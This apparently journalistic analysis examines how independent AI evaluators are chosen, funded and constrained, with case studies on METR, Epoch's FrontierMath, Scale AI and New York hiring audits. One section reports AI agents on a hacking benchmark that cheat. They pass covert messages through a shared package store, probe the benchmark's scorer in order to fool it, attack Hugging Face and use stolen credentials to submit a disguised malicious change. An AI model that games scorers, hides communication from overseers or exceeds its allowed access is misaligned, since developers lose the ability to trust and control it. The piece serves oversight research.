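Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay on September 12, 2026, to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised something similar. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the first evaluator. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess whether they act as intended. They will have access comparable to an Anthropic employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training and talk directly to Anthropic's staff.

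Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge is relevant to problems such as a customer-service system leaking personal data. It seems less relevant to determining whether a model is secretly working against its developer, although Faculty's specialists may have the expertise to do that too.

Accenture's independence is more doubtful. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Anthropic and Accenture agreed in 2025 to train 30,000 people on Claude so that they could help Accenture's clients use it, and in March 2026 Accenture launched a security product powered by Claude. A harsh report on Claude could hurt sales of that product. But a firm of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator might not.

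Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

The voluntary accord that President Trump presented in late September extended the idea of outside evaluation to Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The industry still had not agreed on who should pay evaluators, what they should see or whom they should report to. A company could probably keep its promise by hiring almost any firm it was willing to call independent.

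OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 and linked them to the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

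Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work but considers all four organisations good choices.

Besides choosing the four organisations, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but an open-ended veto would also let it turn away a known critic. OpenAI could protect itself just as well if it gave a written reason for each refusal and let the evaluator publish it.

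Access to employees is limited too. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Staff may also be reluctant to come forward, since OpenAI recently dismissed two researchers who say they lost their jobs because of their contacts with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships,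 and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

The rules on publication are better than those in OpenAI's older contract excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo can still disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

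Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it doesn't give evaluators the employee-level access that Altman had promised. That seems right. The assessors will see training data and unreleased models, far more than most outsiders have seen before, but an employee who noticed something odd could also ask any colleague about it.

### A small field with new money

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reported. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, up from 20 when TIME visited in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

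Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. Anthropic's annual share alone would be nearly three times what METR raised in its best six months. If most of the money goes to evaluators that developers choose, a large firm with commercial ties to the industry could soon employ more evaluators than all the nonprofits combined.

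Anthropic has discussed having METR carry out parts of an embedded evaluation at METR's own expense, but few organisations can raise $71 million. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

### The risk of a monoculture

In a small field with close ties, evaluators could all learn the same methods, worry about the same dangers and overlook others. One sign of this is that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, as METR disclosed in a report cited by NPR. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

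The evaluators that developers choose also cover a narrow range of subjects. Eight of the nine outside evaluators that OpenAI named for GPT-5 studied biological or chemical risks, hacking, autonomy, deception or ways around the safeguards. Only Microsoft's red team also covered psychosocial harms, such as damage to a user's mental health. The four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 all work on alignment, safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI consults doctors and a council on well-being, but they advise the company and don't publish independent tests of its models. A developer that picks only experts in catastrophic risks will learn little about ordinary harms.

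*why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer associated with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation groups are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from those companies. The second argument is somewhat persuasive when the developer picks the evaluator. If a company can go ahead unless an outsider proves its model is dangerous, it benefits from letting only a few outsiders try.

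Developers can argue that very few people have the necessary skills, and the Frontier Model Forum and independent experts agree. Developers also have to consider security, because each additional organisation adds risk. Someone with grey-box access could work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who worked for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks of giving evaluators access. A developer can let evaluators study a model through a controlled connection that keeps the model on its servers, give them accounts that expire automatically, record what they do, or have them work on site. These measures take staff time, so a company can't admit everyone who asks. But since they are available, security is a better reason to supervise newcomers than to exclude them.

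Evaluators with similar backgrounds don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Two former colleagues may use quite different methods, and may be especially eager to prove each other wrong. Goldman's argument implies that what matters is whether they would still agree when they were wrong. A developer could test this by hiding flaws in a model and giving it to two teams. If each team misses 20% of the flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4% of the flaws will be missed by both. If nearly 20% are missed by both, the teams have almost the same blind spots, and hiring the second adds very little. Without results like these, shared careers are a reason to suspect a monoculture but don't prove that one exists.

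### How access builds a record

METR is an example of how access and reputation can reinforce each other. Each invitation it received made the next more likely, although METR may well have deserved them all. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had spent three years at OpenAI. By 2024, METR was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies, according to TIME, and the British government had brought it in to help with its own testing. In 2026, OpenAI turned to METR after the Hugging Face attack and again for its embedded assessments.

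A team with early access can publish findings about a model that no other outsider has seen, so officials and journalists learn the team's name. The team also gets to know the developer's staff and has a secure connection ready for the next model.

Suppose two equally skilled teams apply to test a model, and the developer picks one by tossing a coin. That team then gets nine of the next ten jobs because it has experience. After 11 models, it has written ten reports and the other team has written one. Anyone comparing their records would conclude that the first team was better, and by then it might be, since winning the coin toss led to ten times as much practice.

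A track record, which Goldman considers perhaps the best evidence of expertise, can therefore mislead when developers decide who gets to build one. A long record is still good evidence that a team can do the work, but a short one may only mean that no developer gave the team access. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows and limited access also seem to result from developers sharing their unreleased models voluntarily.

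Teams can also build a reputation by creating tests. SecureBio created a test of practical virology knowledge that became part of the outside evaluation of GPT-5, and Vals AI has grown by building benchmarks. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also be evaluators. OpenAI doesn't require approval for independent tests of its released models, so a newcomer can publish them freely.

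Tests run after release come too late to influence the release decision, and a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities. A self-taught tester can prove that she is good at getting past a chatbot's refusals, but proving that she could measure the model's underlying abilities is much harder.

A developer could fairly easily give her that chance by letting new teams test an older model under supervision, with its safeguards removed and no release date to meet. It could then compare their findings with what established evaluators had reported. An older model contains fewer valuable secrets, although the developer would still need to prevent misuse. Teams that did well would have a record of testing a model without safeguards before they applied to test a new one.

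## Disputed cases: evaluators whose credibility was questioned

METR has one of the longest records of any outside evaluator, yet in 2026 critics questioned its independence because of its work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier disputes involved a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, the US government's choice of Scale AI, and the firms that audit hiring software in New York City. Critics objected mostly to who paid for the work, who set its limits and how little outsiders could check, and rarely claimed that the evaluators lacked skill.

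### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work on a task for long periods without supervision, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), perhaps 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way, and agents stuck with them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

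Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra visits let METR correct at least one mistake. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually the one that organised much of the cheating. METR had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

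METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, a benefit that METR disclosed. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. That is less than 1% of what donors had recently promised METR, so it could probably have paid for the credits itself. But OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off filters that had been blocking analysis of the hacking. METR could not have bought either change without OpenAI's consent.

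A smaller evaluator would also have had trouble paying the $400,000 computing bill. A notice on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page mentioned that figure alongside SB 813, the law under which the state will designate verification bodies. If serious investigations cost that much in computing alone, a designated body with a few employees will need a rich donor, a large fee or free credits from the company it is investigating.

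The tool METR spent those credits on seems a more serious problem than the credits themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Reading one million tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours, so one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. METR therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model powered about 5% of the attackers, and an unreleased OpenAI research model powered nearly all the rest.

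METR found that its AI assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The assistant that wrote this up didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second assistant, which METR had review the episode, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR didn't catch any assistant lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if one had.

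A model from a different developer might have had different biases, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its transcripts. METR checked some of the work by hand. It also argued, correctly, that a reasonable human researcher would have made fewer errors but could not have finished in the time available. METR therefore relied on a tool it didn't trust because it had too little time.

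OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR could not assess the company's safeguards, its planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR concluded that it had, because the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. That answer is useful, but it is also more comfortable for OpenAI than one about how it trains its models would have been.

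OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text. METR also admitted it had worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this worry had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its substantive claims.

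That admission is the best evidence in the case that an evaluator can refuse payment and still feel pressure. American air-crash investigators have less reason to worry about an airline's goodwill because the law lets them demand its records. METR had no such power and had to work on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR and Redwood's work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so its involvement shouldn't count as an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

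METR's competence was hardly in dispute. It checked how much its data had missed by tracing a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. But its resources were limited, and it had more freedom in what it concluded than in what it was allowed to ask.

### The three dismissals

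Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said that she had once needed the access for work and that the IT department had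 never revoked it.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The three wrote to the company's safety leadership, urging it to keep its promise to embed evaluators and to let its researchers talk openly with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

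Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to explain an incident to investigators could easily share more than a vague rule allows. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private, but thinks OpenAI still has to convince its staff that safety advocacy played no part in the firings. The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Written rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, and would have made this dispute much easier to judge.

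Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors. Still, CNBC reported that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. METR had relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand its data. If employees think a frank answer could get them fired, even a skilled and independent evaluator will learn less from them, whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals.

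### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend, as low. In February it had rated that risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the low rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

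Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic would detect a higher risk using its methods.

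An evaluator can consistently agree with a company's conclusion while rejecting the evidence offered for it. But the company can quote the agreement and leave out the criticism, and a reader who sees only that METR thinks the risk is low may assume that METR found Anthropic's evidence persuasive. A verdict that depends on the models' limited abilities also stops applying when the models improve.

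METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine the examples, but they have some reason to take METR's word, because the evidence counted against Anthropic and a reviewer anxious to please the company could have kept quiet about it. They have less reason to trust the reassurance, because part of it concerns an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2, whose abilities nobody outside the company can test.

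Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. They described the work as relatively lightweight, since they had only the report to work from.

METR followed with a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's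 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the terms of METR's three recent investigations had a surprising result.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What the company could do | What METR reported |
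|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, August) | Transcripts, messages and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | No important cuts except those noted |
| Misalignment argument (Anthropic, October) | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No cuts |
| Speed of AI research (Anthropic, November) | About 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Cuts to most of the most informative evidence |

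Anthropic had the most power over the October review but made no cuts to it, probably because METR had seen little that a competitor could use. The November study had better terms and much better evidence, but its readers saw only a small part of that evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and arguably good on safety grounds, but it means that an evaluator's most in-depth work may also be the hardest for others to check. METR partly made up for this by listing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Its terms had also improved since METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss under a non-disclosure agreement that required the company's approval to publish.

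A month before the October review, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it was not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, and named METR as an example. Gyges pointed out that bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also argued that METR was far too small to watch a company of thousands, and that its staff had personal ties to the industry that would disqualify an accountant.

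Gyges also objected to METR's funding, including its free tokens, which are the product AI companies sell. METR had also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The foundation Coefficient Giving funded that programme. Its main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the foundation had expected the money to reach METR but admitted having no proof.

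METR itself had published much of the information about personal ties. The later reviews also count against the strongest version of the argument, since a captured evaluator would probably not have called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, had found just as bluntly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

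Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR can criticise a weak argument, but it can't make Anthropic produce a better one or hold back a model in the meantime. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's November conclusions matched his own and called the work a good illustration of why evaluators are a good idea. The work shows what an evaluator can find out when a company cooperates, but a bank supervisor also has to handle cases where the company stops cooperating.

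### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024. Professional mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it, with answers that a program could check. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

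Epoch disclosed only then, in an update to its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then explained that OpenAI, which had just announced a record score on the benchmark, had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

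Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He wrote that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test.

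Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools or a different selection of problems, and the public o3 was a different version from the one announced. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, and nobody has shown that it trained on the problems. But a developer can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model version or settings that do best on those questions.

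Epoch also decided to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. This was a sensible but limited fix. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems would typically score between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50 through chance alone. The comparison could therefore detect widespread memorisation but would miss a modest unfair advantage.

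Nobody doubted the competence of Epoch or the mathematicians. Epoch's independence had been limited from the beginning, but its reputation suffered only when outsiders learned about its arrangement with OpenAI. The funding alone need not have ruined the benchmark, since good mathematics problems are expensive and someone has to pay for them. The secrecy did more damage, because contributors couldn't decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and people who read about the 25% score in December had no reason to ask who held the answers.

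### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI to test AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements directly with the institute. The new arrangement let smaller developers also have their models tested, by Scale, and decide whether to share the results with the government. The institute and Scale would develop the tests together. In its announcement, Scale said the tests would likely cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and argued that governments would otherwise have to build an expensive testing service of their own. Scale did not publish any criteria by which the institute had chosen it.

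Scale had relevant experience. Its research lab had worked on a test of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and the Defense Department had hired the company in 2024 to work out how to test large language models, FedScoop reported. The obvious worry at the time was that Scale mainly sold training data to developers.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Summer Yue, the research director who had praised the government agreement in Scale's announcement, later moved to Meta as well. Scale said it remained independent and would not share other customers' confidential data with Meta. Two large customers, OpenAI and Google, still reduced their work with it.

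Most of the public argument was about customers' data, but the investment mattered just as much for Scale's role as the institute's chosen evaluator, because a developer now owned nearly half of the company. Readers would wonder about favouritism if Scale gave a Meta model a high score or a rival's model a low one. To be evaluated, a rival would also have had to show an unreleased model to a company part-owned by Meta.

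Existing definitions of independence handle this case badly. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but Meta could argue that its non-voting shares give it no control. Europe's Code forbids financial dependence on the developer whose model is being tested, which might rule Scale out for Meta's models but not for Google's. Scale's staff were presumably as skilled in July as in May, but the grounds for recognising the company had changed within four months. An authority that designates evaluators needs a rule requiring them to report a change of ownership, and the power to suspend them while it examines the consequences.

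### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, before any government had a system for recognising evaluators of frontier models. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tools.

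The auditor's central calculation is the "impact ratio", which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 28% of Black women and its highest rate is 40%, for white men, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.7. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and continue to use the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

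The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. Anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool is ineligible. So is anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules require no training, experience or licence, so customers have to judge an auditor's competence for themselves.

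Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and identified four roles that people calling themselves auditors were playing. Auditors also struggled greatly to get data from employers and from the vendors who built the tools, and even a fully independent auditor can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing whom the tool selected. Groves and colleagues concluded that the city had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because lobbying had narrowed the legal definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered theirs exempt.

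For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a jobseeker would, for the documents that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 95% of employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some used no such tool and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Employers make that decision themselves and needn't explain it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

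A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had not done much better. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but a gap that large suggests that the department didn't know what to look for or hadn't looked very hard.

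New York's experience is relevant to the laws that California and Illinois have since passed, though its audits, which calculate impact ratios by simple division, are much easier than testing a frontier model. Even so, the city needed auditors who could get the data, employers who couldn't exempt themselves, and officials who could spot a missing or worthless audit, and its definition of independence didn't provide any of these. California at least requires its registered auditors to disclose gaps in their access, which would have revealed the data problem in New York.

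### How far the cases can be generalised

Critics could raise these disputes because the evaluators had disclosed something to criticize, so the disputes don't show how often evaluators are compromised. METR published the credits it received, its social ties and its worries about offending developers, and critics used all of them. Google DeepMind did not name the outsiders who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so critics could not check their shareholdings for conflicts of interest. An evaluator that has faced no controversy may be scrupulous, or may have disclosed very little.

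METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is enough on its own to show that an evaluator can refuse a fee and still soften its wording with the company's goodwill in mind. Scale's history shows that an evaluator can lose the grounds for its official standing without changing its tests.

None of the cases shows that a conflict of interest changed a result. METR might have written the same report if it had paid for its own credits, and o3 might have scored 25% on problems that OpenAI had never seen. To find out, researchers would need to compare evaluators who do similar work for different funders, ideally assigned at random.

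## Experiments on auditors, raters and forecasters

Economists made that comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other researchers showed the same chatbot conversations to people of different backgrounds, or asked AI specialists and skilled forecasters the same questions about the future. None of these studies tested organisations that evaluate frontier models, but they help separate the effects of payment, background and reputation, which are hard to tell apart in cases like METR's.

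### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the written rules, which looked strict. Members of an audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. An audit firm couldn't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

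Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, but late in the second year the engineers made surprise visits to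 a sample of these factories too.

Those visits showed how bad the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors hired by the factories reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, most of them just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

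Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and the same firm was more likely to report a violation when the factory hadn't hired it. Changing the auditors' incentives therefore changed the results, even though their qualifications stayed the same. So certification and limits on repeat work had not been enough to keep auditors honest while the factory was their client.

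Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Part of that estimate depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders, which probably explains why they were the ones to respond. This suggests that honest reports reduced pollution partly because the regulator acted on them.

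The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But this compares one year with the next, which is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison between factories.

### What carries over to AI

The plan by Kalkar and colleagues is close to the Gujarat package, with a common fund, assigned evaluators and inspections of finished work. California's verification bodies will look more like Gujarat's old system, since developers will choose and pay them, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The experiment is a good reason to prefer the Kalkar plan, but it gives much less reason to expect most of the benefit from adopting only one part, such as central payment.

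Duflo and colleagues think that the basic conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, but that the right remedy will vary. They suggest, for example, that assignments might last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluators, who have to learn a developer's systems before they can test them well.

AI evaluators may also have less room for improvement. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up their numbers, and none of the disputes over AI evaluators has involved anything so crude. Paying evaluators centrally would not address METR's worry about developers' goodwill, because METR took no fee. Assigning evaluators at random would help more, if developers had to give them access.

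The biggest difference between chimney tests and AI evaluations is how repeatable the results are. Two AI evaluators can get very different numbers from the same model because one has a larger computing budget or writes better prompts, whereas two engineers using the same equipment on the same chimney should get about the same number.

Repeating an evaluation is a good way to expose one that was too weak. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 5 of 50 hacking tasks, and a second team then gets it to solve 15. The first evaluator may have been lazy, or the second team may have had better tools. If the score of 15 had come first, a later score of 5 wouldn't refute it, because the model did solve 15 tasks. But a danger may still exist even if both teams fail to find it.

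A bonus for accuracy would need care for the same reason. The Gujarat experiment rewarded auditors for agreeing with the engineers. If an AI evaluator were rewarded for agreeing with a second team, it could earn the most by copying that team's methods, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that either was right. It would be safer to reward evaluators for tasks with known answers, such as finding flaws that an examiner has hidden in a model. Inspectors could also check that an evaluator made all the attempts it reported and scored them correctly.

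### Raters who see different dangers

Some safety questions may have no correct answer. Whether a model's joke about race is harmful depends partly on who is judging, unlike whether the model can break into a server, which is a matter of fact. Companies have usually settled subjective questions by asking a few raters and taking the majority view.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more raters than usual to judge conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. In one set, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same answer, which left 104. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation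 and similar problems, and a single "yes" made a conversation "unsafe".

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the smaller set. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

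A gap of that size could easily decide the outcome in ordinary practice, where three to five raters judge each conversation. If a company picked three raters at random, the chance that a majority would call the exchange unsafe would be about 30% if they came from people like the White raters and about 78% if they came from people like the Black raters, even if both panels were equally careful.

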